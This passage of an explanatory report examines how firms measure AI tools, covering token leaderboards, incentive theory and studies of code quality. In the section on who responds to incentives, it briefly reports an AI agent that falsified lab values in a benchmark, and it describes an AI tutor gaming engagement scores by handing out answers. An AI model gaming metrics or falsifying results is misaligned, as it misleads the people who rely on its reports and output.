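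In most of these experiments, the errors were also the user's own, such as choosing the wrong menu item. When an AI system makes the error, the user may have no reason to suspect it. The older research is a good reason to check ratings against performance, but it cannot show how much the two differ for AI.

### What firms track for AI

The most detailed public figures come from software teams. LeadDev's *AI Impact Report 2025* surveyed 883 people in software engineering, most of them managers or senior engineers. LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser, worked on it with DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity and so has an interest in showing that firms measure badly. Only 18% of respondents said their organisation measured the impact of AI tools. Another 40% said it was still working out how to, 31% said it did not, and 11% did not know.

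The table sorts what the measuring organisations tracked into DeLone and McLean's boxes.

| Box in the model | What organisations tracked | Share of those measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Information quality | Code maintainability, as staff rated it | 31% |
| Information quality | Changes that failed or that engineers reversed | 28% |
| Use | Daily or weekly users | 36% |
| User satisfaction | Staff opinion of the tools | 37% |
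| Net benefits (gains) | Development time per feature | 47% |
| Net benefits (gains) | Time saved per engineer each week | 40% |
| Net benefits (gains) | Return on investment | 14% |
| Net benefits (costs) | Time spent reviewing and updating AI code | 39% |
| Net benefits (costs) | Infrastructure costs | 20% |

Time was the most common measure. Far fewer respondents tracked failed or reversed changes, the closest measure on the list to an error rate. If 28% of the 18% tracked them, that is about 5% of all respondents. The share of teams that know their failure rate is probably higher, since many record failures without connecting them to AI.

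The figures don't clearly show that firms neglect quality. Fewer organisations counted failed changes than counted users, but the gap was only eight points among roughly 160 respondents, which could easily be chance. The 39% who tracked time spent on reviewing and updating AI code were recording one of the main burdens of errors. Among organisations that measured AI's impact, 54% said that it had reduced their technical debt, meaning flaws and shortcuts in code that will need fixing later, compared with 23% of all respondents. This suggests that firms that measure AI's impact are not simply ignoring quality, though it doesn't show that measurement improves quality, because well-run teams may be better at both.

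Almost half of respondents (48%) listed inaccurate or invented answers among the problems their organisation had recently had with AI, and 60% listed a lack of clear metrics. Still, 59% thought AI had made their engineers more productive. Because so few organisations measured the effect, many of those answers must have been based on impressions.

A year later, firms were measuring more. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026), which previewed the next edition of the survey, reported that 58% of respondents' organisations measured AI's impact by token usage. Only 19% of respondents thought this was effective, and 57% thought it was not. A summary page for LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026) adds that 26% reported major productivity gains but only 31% measured them. Many organisations therefore seem to have tracked token usage without measuring productivity gains.

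Senior executives give a more flattering picture. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a 2025 survey of more than 800 leaders at large companies found that over 70% were putting metrics for return on investment in place. Part of the difference from LeadDev's 18% must come from the samples, as about half of LeadDev's respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people. Executives may also know about financial reviews that engineers never see, or describe plans as if they had already carried them out. A return on investment calculated from hours saved can still miss wrong answers.

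The advice that firms receive also tends to emphasise use and benefits. McKinsey's *From promise to impact*, written for companies that want to measure AI, starts with whether users are adopting the tools as intended and whether customer experience and profits are improving. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) lists among its main findings that 80% of respondents say AI has made them more productive, which is almost exactly what Davis meant by perceived usefulness. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *What AI usage is really telling us about enterprise adoption*, Malte Ubl argues that businesses should care more about what people use than about how models rank in tests. This makes some sense where engineers choose freely among models for their own tasks, since their choices then reflect failures that a public test might miss, but less where an employer rewards use.

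The argument's first premise, that firms judge AI by metrics they already have, is only partly right. Time per feature is a familiar metric, and the software teams that measured AI relied on it most. But many teams had no metric and relied on opinion, and token counts, the most fashionable metric of early 2026, didn't exist at firms before they had AI. Firms got these counts because vendors charge by the token, which made them easy to collect whether or not they were informative.

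### Who looks for errors

The people who build AI systems do most of the error checking. In the study by Pan and colleagues, teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the output of 74% of deployed agents. Three-quarters of the teams interviewed used expert feedback or A/B tests instead of formal benchmarks. In an A/B test, different users get different versions and the team compares the results. An expert who reads the output can catch a wrong answer directly, but an A/B test reveals one only if it changes the results being compared.

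These teams also took precautions they did not need in order to do well on productivity metrics. Some released an agent within the firm first, where mistakes did less damage, and agents that served outsiders usually assisted an expert who made the final check. Pan and colleagues also found that firms favour speed as a measure of success partly because a team can compare completion times straight away, but may need a long trial to show that an agent has reduced risk.

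Even companies that sell AI products can be casual about testing them. *AlphaEval* (2026), which presents tests based on real business tasks, includes a survey of 27 such companies. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. Nearly two-thirds had little confidence that a new model version improved their product. If the seller cannot tell whether an update has helped, a customer who relies on a weekly report of closed tickets probably can't either. The sample is very small, though, and the companies may have been unusually interested in evaluation, since the researchers were recruiting partners for a benchmark.

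Unlike firms, academic researchers mostly measure technical performance. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) reviewed published evaluations of AI agents and found that 83% measured technical performance, 30% measured how the agents affected or suited people, and only 15% did both. Researchers have often studied whether agents complete test tasks correctly, but much less often what happens when a real workplace uses an agent for several months. Neither a published benchmark nor an adoption dashboard measures how often a system will be wrong about a buyer's own returns policy.

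### The token leaderboards of 2026

When firms began counting the tokens their staff used, a fashion people in the industry called "tokenmaxxing", they soon saw that employees who know their use is being measured may inflate it. In 2025, Meta's head of personnel told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation for 2026. An employee then built a ranking of the company's heaviest users, called Claudeonomics after Anthropic's Claude models. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost Meta over $1.4 million at list prices. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals.

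Executives elsewhere encouraged the same idea. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Both companies had an interest in encouraging AI use, since Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens and Meta was spending heavily on AI.

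The Claudeonomics board closed in April, two days after the news site The Information wrote about it. Accounts of the reason differ. LeadDev says Meta was worried about rewarding consumption. But according to Munis, the notice on the board gave leaks of its data as the reason, and Meta said the employee had removed it without being asked. The company kept a separate, official token dashboard for software engineers.

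Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began to track token consumption on internal leaderboards. Slashdot's *Amazon Employees Are 'Tokenmaxxing' Due To Pressure To Use AI Tools* (2026) quotes a Financial Times report from May that some staff were giving an in-house agent tool called MeshClaw unnecessary work to raise their token counts. Amazon had told employees that it would not use token statistics in performance evaluations, but several did not believe it, and one said, "Managers are looking at it."

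Employees had some grounds for suspicion. Amazon at first let all staff see each team's statistics and later limited them to the employee and their manager, according to HCAMag, a human resources magazine, so the managers who write reviews could still see them. A promise to keep the statistics out of formal reviews also does little if managers bring them up in conversation, and one Amazon employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they were not using AI enough.

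Amazon then switched off its main ranking, Kirorank. Its announcement, reported by 404 Media, said the board had achieved its aim of getting people to use AI. Some employees suspected the real problems were cheating and expense. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, said Kirorank's creators had good intentions but acknowledged that padding had raised costs. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he told staff, according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Amazon also said Kirorank had never been a formal or approved tool.

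Other firms also cut back, mostly because of costs. Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting staff use of AI by June. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) described a Meta memo announcing budgets, spending limits and real-time tracking. Bosworth had also changed his tone, writing in a memo quoted in Parekh's *AI* that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind."

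The episode is good evidence that people will game a usage metric even when their employer says it carries no formal reward, but weaker evidence of how common the gaming was. The reports rely on a few unnamed employees, and nobody has published an estimate of the share of tokens staff wasted. Manu Narayan, chief information officer of the software company GitLab, told LeadDev that it is hard to tell whether someone is padding their use or needs to give the model so much material.

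It also doesn't show that any firm chose a less reliable model. The boards ranked employees, and none of the reports describes a team picking a tool because it made more mistakes. Counting tokens could in principle reward using a less reliable model, since an agent that fails four times before succeeding uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once. But people who don't have to worry about cost may equally choose the best model available. A consultant at Bain told ABC News that many users at the firms she advised defaulted to Claude Opus, one of the more expensive models, even for writing emails.

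The retreat may have had more effect on which models people use. Firms looking to cut their bills became interested in "model routing", which sends easy requests to cheaper models and hard ones to stronger models. Whether this makes answers less reliable depends on how accurately the router identifies hard requests. A firm that watches only its token bill would see the saving immediately but might never see the extra mistakes. It may also miss errors that heavy use had already caused. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, warns that developers under pressure to maximise output may accept poor AI-written code, but the firms that cut back in 2026 mostly gave cost as their reason.

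Some proposed replacements for token counts don't measure correctness either. Scott Wu, chief executive of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, told Fortune (2026) that firms should try ranking engineers by how much they produce. Amazon adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. Both are closer to real work than a token count, but output can include faulty code, and Amazon's measure depends on how the company decides that code is useful.

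### The case for usage targets

There is still a sensible argument for counting use at the start. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised Amazon's ranking but said that people are rigid in how they work and that most won't try something new without an incentive, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Davis's model supports him, because if people ignore a tool they wrongly believe is useless, a target that makes them try it gives them a chance to find out. In the research on computers, returns often came only after people had spent time learning, so waiting for proof of value could delay the benefits.

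Ankit Jain, founder of The Hangar, similarly told LeadDev that firms were right to adopt the metric but wrong to manage performance with a number meant to introduce people to a tool. The distinction is useful but may be hard to maintain. Amazon described Kirorank as a way to raise awareness, but some staff still treated it as a test.

There is little evidence that the leaderboards achieved even this limited purpose. In LeadDev's surveys, the share of respondents reporting wide adoption of AI tools was 31% in 2025 and 70% in 2026, though the categories were worded differently. Better models and cheaper access alone could explain the increase. A firm could learn more by removing the target and seeing whether people keep using AI. Duolingo, the language-learning company, has done roughly this. It announced in April 2025 that it would consider AI use in performance reviews and dropped the idea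 about a year later, according to *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026). If its staff now use AI as much as before, that would suggest they find it useful, though the company would still have to check their work to know whether they are right.

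## Why a partial measure favours visible output

The argument's second premise is that productivity metrics record output sooner and more fully than errors. Whether this leads a firm to choose the wrong system depends on how many errors go unnoticed and how much they cost.

### A calculation with two models

Suppose the retailer's two support assistants each work for a month, and the retailer can put a dollar value on the results. Each assistant handles *n* cases and gets a share *q* of them wrong. A correct case is worth *v* to the retailer, and a wrong one costs it *c* in refunds, repeat calls and lost customers.

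True value = *n*[(1 − *q*)*v* − *qc*]

The retailer doesn't see every error. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of errors that somebody notices and attributes to the assistant before the retailer judges it. The rest look like successes, so the retailer credits the assistant with *v* for each of them.

Measured value = *n*[(1 − *dq*)*v* − *dqc*]

Suppose a correct case is worth $10 and a wrong one costs $60. Assistant A handles 1,000 cases and gets 10% of them wrong. Assistant B handles 850, gets 2% of them wrong and passes another 150 to staff.

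| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases handled | 1,000 | 850 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 17 |
| Measured value if the retailer detects no errors | $10,000 | $8,500 |
| Measured value if it detects 10% | $9,300 | $8,381 |
| Measured value if it detects 50% | $6,500 | $7,905 |
| True value | $3,000 | $7,310 |

At a detection rate of 10%, the retailer keeps A, although B is worth more than twice as much. A's 150 extra cases immediately add $1,500 to its figures. A also makes 83 more errors than B, and each costs $70, because the retailer loses $60 and wrongly counts $10 for a success. Those errors cost $5,810 in total, but A stays ahead until the retailer detects $1,500 of that, which happens at a detection rate of about 26%.

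The retailer can therefore miss most errors and still choose correctly. If each error cost $600 instead of $60, the retailer would need to detect only about 3% of them. This is somewhat reassuring for firms whose mistakes are expensive, but an error may be expensive because it goes unnoticed for a long time, as with bad tax advice.

Preferring output to accuracy is sometimes right. A makes the firm more money than the more accurate model whenever an error costs less than about $8, even if the firm detects every error. This might be true of an assistant that drafts product descriptions, if an editor can fix a bad draft in a minute.

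The calculation gives no value to the 150 cases that B passes on to staff. If staff resolve them at a profit, B's lead grows. The lead would disappear only if those cases cost the retailer about $29 each. The calculation also assumes that the retailer detects the same share of both assistants' errors, which may not be true. Suppose B marks its doubtful answers, so staff find all 17 of its errors, while A states every answer with equal confidence. A then looks better unless staff find at least 38% of its errors, so marking doubtful answers can lower an assistant's score even though it helps customers.

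Having more assistants to choose from can make the result worse. Suppose a third assistant handles 1,100 cases and gets 15% wrong. Its true value is −$550, so the retailer would be better off without it. But at a detection rate of 10%, its measured value is $9,845, the highest of the three. A retailer that picks the highest score would therefore choose it, even if nobody designed it to exploit the metric.

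### When effort can move between tasks

So far the assistants' work has stayed the same whatever the retailer measures. But people usually respond to what their employer measures, and *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard theory of how they do so. It covers jobs in which an employer can measure only some parts of the work. In one of its examples, a factory pays workers for each item they make but can't easily judge quality, so workers may make more items of lower quality.

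The model works as follows for an invented support worker.

1. The worker divides the day between closing tickets and checking answers. Both are valuable to the employer, who can count only the tickets.
2. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each ticket closed.
3. Time is limited, so an hour spent on tickets makes an hour of checking harder to fit in. In economists' terms, the two kinds of effort are substitutes.
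4. A larger bonus leads the worker to close more tickets and check fewer answers.
5. The employer chooses the bonus by weighing the gain from the tickets against the loss from the missing checks.

In simplified notation, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is:

bonus = (*B*₁ − *sB*₂) / (1 + *R*)

*B*₁ is the value of an extra hour on tickets, *B*₂ the value of an extra hour of checking, and *s* the amount of checking that each extra hour on tickets displaces. *R* is zero or more and rises with the amount of luck in the ticket count and with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, both of which make bonuses a more expensive way to motivate people.

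Suppose an hour on tickets is worth $30 and an hour of checking is worth $50. If an extra hour on tickets displaces 12 minutes of checking, the top of the formula is 30 − 10 = 20, and a bonus makes sense. If it displaces 36 minutes, the top is zero and the employer should pay no bonus. If it displaces more than 36 minutes, the best bonus is negative, so the employer would gain by discouraging work that is itself worth $30 an hour. A negative bonus is hard to use when workers can close fewer tickets, so in practice the employer should again pay no bonus.

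Even a perfect ticket count wouldn't solve this problem, because the employer would still have no measure of checking.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a stronger result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily see whether the builder finishes on time, but can't put courtesy or attention to detail into a contract. Suppose the job is worthless without that care. Any bonus for speed leads the builder to put all effort into speed, and the owner gets nothing of value. With a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to favour either part of the job and is willing to divide the time as the owner asks. The best contract of this kind therefore has no bonus, even for a builder who doesn't mind financial risk.

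This proof makes three strong assumptions: the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus, an hour on one part of the job is as tiring as an hour on the other, and the job is worth nothing without care. If the last assumption fails, a small bonus for speed may be worth paying.

The conclusion reverses when effort on one task makes the other easier. For example, a support worker who checks answers may learn the returns policy and close later tickets faster. A bonus for closing tickets then encourages checking as well, and the best bonus is larger than it would be if closing tickets were the only task. Managers who expect speed and quality to improve together are assuming something like this, and in some jobs they may be right.

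Holmstrom and Milgrom note that commercial construction contracts often reward finishing on time, but home renovation contracts rarely do. They suggest that rewarding speed is less dangerous in commercial work because buyers can specify and check quality. They acknowledge that another plausible reason is that homeowners often change the design, which would void a deadline clause. They also cite studies finding that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, instead of independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. These patterns fit the theory but are only indirect evidence that quality suffers when firms reward the measured part of a job.

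### Distortion and Goodhart's law

In 1992, the economist George Baker examined how even a single measure of a single job can mislead if the actions that raise the measure are not the ones that raise value. Economists call this problem "distortion". An employer can reduce noise, which is random error in a measure, by collecting more data, but a year of ticket counts is just as distorted as a week of them.

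Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, use Baker's idea in a model where a manager knows more than the owners about what each action will achieve. A support worker may have the same advantage. Suppose the worker can tell that a customer with a complicated complaint will give up if sent a link to the help page. Sending the link would close the ticket without helping the customer. A firm's past data might show that workers who closed more tickets had happier customers, but the firm can't infer from this what workers will do once it pays them per closed ticket.

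Baker later expressed the mismatch as an angle, which allows a simple calculation of the loss. Suppose that a little more effort on answering customers adds 3 units of value and the same effort on checking adds 4. Draw value as an arrow that goes 3 across and 4 up. A measure that counts only answers is an arrow pointing straight across. If the two kinds of effort don't compete, their costs rise at the same rate and the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus captures this share of the possible gain:

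share of the gain = (cos *β*)²

Here *β* is the angle between the arrows. Its cosine is 3/5, so the employer gets 36% of what it could gain by rewarding value directly. If the measure also counted checking, at half the weight of answering, the share would rise to 80%. A crude measure of quality may therefore be worth having even if its weights are wrong.

Goodhart's law is the popular version of this idea. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) traces it to Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation about monetary policy, which Marilyn Strathern put in general form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the token counts on Amazon's leaderboard became a poorer guide to real use once staff padded them.

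The law is a useful warning, but it doesn't predict how much damage a target will do in a particular case. A target that stays close to what a firm wants may do very little harm. The damage also depends on the people involved. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Wu on regulations that rely on a specific test, such as a crash test with a dummy. It found that organisations without strong internal alignment overwhelmingly designed for the test instead of the regulation's wider purpose.

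### Who responds when the work is done by AI

Economists developed these theories for people who get tired and want to earn money. An AI model in a support chat earns no wage and doesn't skimp on one customer's answer to save energy for the next, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus doesn't directly apply to it.

Catalini and colleagues nevertheless treat AI systems as agents in the economic sense, which pursue what they can measure at the expense of what people intended. Some systems do behave this way. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, for example, an agent falsified lab values. But this behaviour comes from a model's training and instructions, so economic theory alone can't predict how often it will happen.

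The theory applies more directly to the people who sell, manage and check AI systems. A vendor has a limited number of engineers, who can work on making the system resolve more tickets or give fewer wrong answers. If customers pay for each resolved ticket, an improvement in the number resolved brings in revenue as soon as it works, while a reduction in wrong answers does so only if customers notice it and are willing to pay for it.

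Research on privatisation raises a similar concern. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) describes a 1997 article by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny about contractors who run public services. Private contractors have stronger reasons than government managers both to improve quality and to cut costs. But if the contract can't specify quality, their incentive to cut costs is typically too strong. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny were especially concerned about private prisons. A business can probably replace its support software more easily than a government can replace a prison operator, so competition may restrain AI vendors more, provided the business finds out about the software's errors.

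Managers and staff also have to divide their time. A manager can spend an afternoon moving more work to the AI system or reading a sample of its answers. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker, an employee who reviews AI output under a ticket target has less time for other tickets with each check. Catalini and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick's observation that firms' existing metrics rarely capture careful checking, and that some employees secretly use AI to produce more.

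The detection rate in the retailer's calculation therefore depends partly on what the retailer rewards, and it may also depend on how reliable the AI is. Catalini and colleagues describe a model by Athey and others in which workers gather less information themselves when an AI makes most of the decisions. In that model, a firm can sometimes do better by leaving decisions to people, or even by investing less in the AI's reliability, because a less reliable system keeps people attentive. If this is right, a more reliable system could make fewer mistakes while staff caught a smaller share of them.

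A bonus for output doesn't prove that a firm neglects quality, though. Chaigneau and colleagues consider owners who care about two things, such as profit and social impact, but can measure profit much better. Paying a manager for measured impact would encourage them to improve the score more than the impact itself. The owners may do better to appoint someone who cares about impact even more than they do, and then offer strong rewards for profit. The manager would still pursue impact, and the rewards would keep them from giving up too much profit for it. An outsider who saw only the pay contract would wrongly conclude that the owners cared only about profit.

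Their model is about managers, but a buyer of AI might do something similar. A firm that can't count wrong answers could choose an AI system that tends to decline when it is unsure, and then press its staff to handle as many cases as possible. This works only if the firm can tell which systems are cautious. A system that declines too often also leaves most of the work undone.

A partial measure can cause harm without any of these responses. In the retailer's calculation, the third assistant won without anyone changing their behaviour.

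### The cost of checking

The retailer could avoid the problem by checking more answers, so the argument also needs a reason why it doesn't. Catalini and colleagues offer one in a model of the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which people usually mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as humans. They compare the costs of doing a task with AI and of checking the result:

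cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience

A firm uses AI for a task if it costs less than paying a person. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than the firm has budgeted for it. The cost of checking depends partly on how long the outcome takes to become known, because whoever approves the work remains responsible until then. A programmer learns about some coding errors within milliseconds, but a venture capitalist may wait years to learn that an investment was bad. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often foresee how something will turn out. However, hiring better experts makes checking more expensive if their wages rise faster than their efficiency.

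The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do economically minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, AI can do 60 economically and people can afford to check 40, a gap of 20 percentage points. If AI can do all 40 of the checkable tasks, 20 of its tasks run unchecked. But if it can do none of them, all 60 of its tasks run unchecked, although the gap is the same. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and say the danger comes from the unchecked tasks, not the gap itself.

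From their assumptions they derive four main results.

- As computing power grows without limit, AI can do every task economically, while human experience still limits how much people can check.
- If automation takes away the routine work through which people gain experience, and no other practice replaces it, checking becomes more expensive.
- Where the gap is larger, AI systems end up following people's intentions less closely, unless people put more effort into supervising them.
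- Larger checking budgets, more training and faster feedback all increase the share of work that people can check.

The first result follows almost immediately from the two cost formulas, because computing power appears in only one of them. Catalini and colleagues also take wages and checking budgets as given in their core model, and they assume that a larger gap makes systems drift further from what people want. The proofs depend on these assumptions and are not evidence for them.

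The most important assumption is about AI that checks other AI. When Catalini and colleagues include such checking, its cost also falls as computing power grows, and the measured gap can close. They still expect problems because a system and its checker may miss the same errors, and they assume a large penalty for this. If different models, automated tests and other tools catch enough of each other's mistakes, checking could also become cheap, and the pessimistic forecast would be much less convincing.

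Their model also treats unverifiable AI work as useless. That is too strong an assumption in the retailer's case, because a customer who receives the correct refund deadline benefits whether or not anyone checks the answer, and even assistant A gets 90% of its cases right.

Some tasks are already easy to check. Catalini and colleagues cite mathematical proofs and protein structures, where people can confirm a result without understanding how the AI found it. They also note that the first AI products to become popular were mostly for chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge within seconds. For work like this, people may detect enough faults for a business to choose the right system using an ordinary productivity metric. The problem should be worse for long tasks whose faults take months to appear.

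### Errors that other people pay for

A firm may also know about errors and decide not to prevent them. Catalini and colleagues describe a firm that keeps spending on checks until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in harm it would have to pay for. If customers or the public bear most of the harm, the firm stops early, and if it bears none of the harm, it does only the minimum. The same reasoning explains why factories pollute, so it needs no unusual assumptions about AI.

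They call the harmful part of this unchecked work a "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality here is harm to people outside a transaction, and the Trojan Horse is work that passes its tests and meets its targets but fails to do what people wanted. One of their examples is an AI tutor that keeps pupils engaged and satisfied by giving them the answers. The school sees good engagement scores, but the pupils learn less and are worse off later.

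Firms may also check too little because some of the benefit goes to others. A company that tests an AI system thoroughly can produce tools and safety knowledge that its competitors use for free. In a short formal argument, Catalini and colleagues show that each firm then checks less than would be best for everyone. They add that unchecked work may drive out checked work when buyers can't tell them apart, which economists call adverse selection. They call these extensions a sketch and leave the full formal treatment for a later version.

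Finding errors is separate from paying for them. Suppose the retailer detects every error but bears only 10% of the $60 harm, or $6, while customers bear the rest. A is now worth $8,400 to the retailer and B is worth $8,228. The retailer still prefers A, even though B is better by $4,310 once customers' losses are counted.

The retailer switches from A to B once it bears about 13% of the harm, which complaints and lost business might easily bring about. But if it detects only half of the errors, it must bear about 44% of the harm from the detected ones before it prefers B. Better detection and greater liability can therefore partly replace each other, but a firm that detects less than about 26% of errors would choose A even if it bore all the harm from the errors it found.

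## Whether faster output hides more errors

The faster assistant came out ahead in the retailer's calculation because the retailer missed most of the assistant's errors. To find out whether this happens in practice, researchers have to measure both how much work people produce with AI and how good that work is once someone has checked it. Few studies do both, and the evidence, which comes mostly from programmers and office staff, is mixed.

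### Time saved, as felt and as measured

Firms often ask their staff how many hours AI saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how accurate such estimates are. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. The trial covered tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

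The measure was:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning who read about the study's design also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

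The programmers logged their own hours for each task, but they couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they had to guess how many hours it saved. The chief financial officers who reported larger productivity gains than their own revenue figures implied had to make a similar guess.

Quality stayed fairly constant in the trial because other contributors usually reviewed the work before accepting it, and the measured time included making the changes they asked for. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into bringing AI code up to a high standard. A company with weaker reviews might have seen faster work and more faults.

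Counting output instead of time can give a very different impression. Becker and colleagues cite earlier field studies in which AI raised the number of lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review before merging them into the main code) by 14% to 51%. AI can raise all these counts without anyone getting more done if it writes longer code or programmers split one change into several. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives a possible example from the company's own data. Developers using AI completed 21% more tasks but merged 98% more pull requests, while their organisations delivered software no faster. Faros sells engineering analytics, so it has an interest in showing that simple counts mislead.

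The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR believes AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much.

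Some participants in the second experiment also said that the quality of their code and the amount of documentation or testing they added differed depending on whether they could use AI. Even an accurate measure of time saved can therefore compare work of different quality. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI had increased people's speed and how much it had increased the value of their work, but warned that respondents have trouble answering such questions accurately.

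### Code that becomes harder to maintain

Software projects keep a dated record of every change, which lets researchers look for problems that appear after the first burst of work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The researchers dated adoption from when someone first added a Cursor settings file.

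Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose an automatic checker finds 100 possible faults in each of two projects. A year later, it finds 150 in the project that adopted Cursor and 115 in the other. If both counts would have grown by the same proportion without Cursor, then Cursor raised the number by about 30%, because 150 is about 1.3 times 115.

He and colleagues found that projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from the automatic checker rose by 30% and the code's complexity, a measure of how hard it is to follow, rose by 42%. Both increases lasted. A manager who kept counting lines of code after the first month would have seen output return to normal, so even this crude metric would have corrected the first impression. It would not have shown that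 the code had become more complex.

Warnings and complexity are only indirect signs of error. A warning may concern bad style that never harms a user, and larger programs naturally have more warnings. When He and colleagues controlled for code size, Cursor no longer had a clear effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. Much of the rise in both therefore came from having more code, which can take more work to maintain but isn't evidence that each line was worse.

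He and colleagues also estimated that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added later by about 65%. This probably doesn't explain why the gains vanished within two months, since complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel them. They think some teams may have been disappointed and stopped using Cursor. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors, so the results may not carry over to a company with dedicated reviewers.

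Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied a similar method to coding agents, which can write a whole pull request with little supervision. Most of the projects adopted agents in mid-2025. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, commits rose by 36% and complexity by 35%. In another 117, which had already used AI inside their code editors, complexity rose by 43% but output barely changed. However, some of these projects had become more complex than their comparison group two months before the first recorded use of an agent, so agents may not have caused the whole increase.

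*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal et al., 2026), a later analysis of the same projects, suggests that the damage depends on how teams use agents. It compared projects with and without written instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and by 27% in those with them, while output rose in both groups. Teams that write instructions may be more careful in general or use better models, and the paper presents the result as a hypothesis to test. Still, it shows that teams can produce more with a smaller loss of quality.

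### Changes that teams had to undo

A better sign of error is a revert, when someone undoes a change after the project has accepted it. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents and a matched group of human programmers, from December 2024 to July 2025. Teams reverted 11.5% of the accepted human changes, compared with 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Cognition's Devin.

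A team that counted only accepted changes would miss this difference. He and colleagues cite research by Watanabe and others in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests by the agent Claude Code. That result was encouraging but didn't show how the code performed afterwards. Reverts are also an incomplete measure, because teams don't revert errors they haven't noticed. Teams may also have given some agents easier work, which would make those agents look more reliable.

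Google's DORA programme surveys software professionals each year about throughput, meaning the speed of delivery, and instability, which includes how often a release causes a problem that someone has to fix. In its 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. DORA (2025) found that people who used AI more reported higher throughput but still reported more instability. TechTarget's *Google DORA* described the higher throughput as software delivery catching up with AI coding tools.

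DORA found no sign that instability did less harm where people used more AI. Instability still went with worse products and more burnout. This weakens one possible defence of faster output, that a team that releases quickly can also repair its mistakes quickly.

Yet 59% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their code, and only 10% thought it had made it worse. They may be right about their own code if releases fail because reviewers and tests can't keep up with the number of changes. They may also be overrating it. DORA's measure of AI adoption includes how much a person trusts AI output, and people who trust it will tend to rate AI-assisted code highly. The same bias should make them report fewer failures, so the finding on instability is more convincing than the finding on code quality. Both findings come from a survey taken at one time, so neither can show that AI caused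 the difference.

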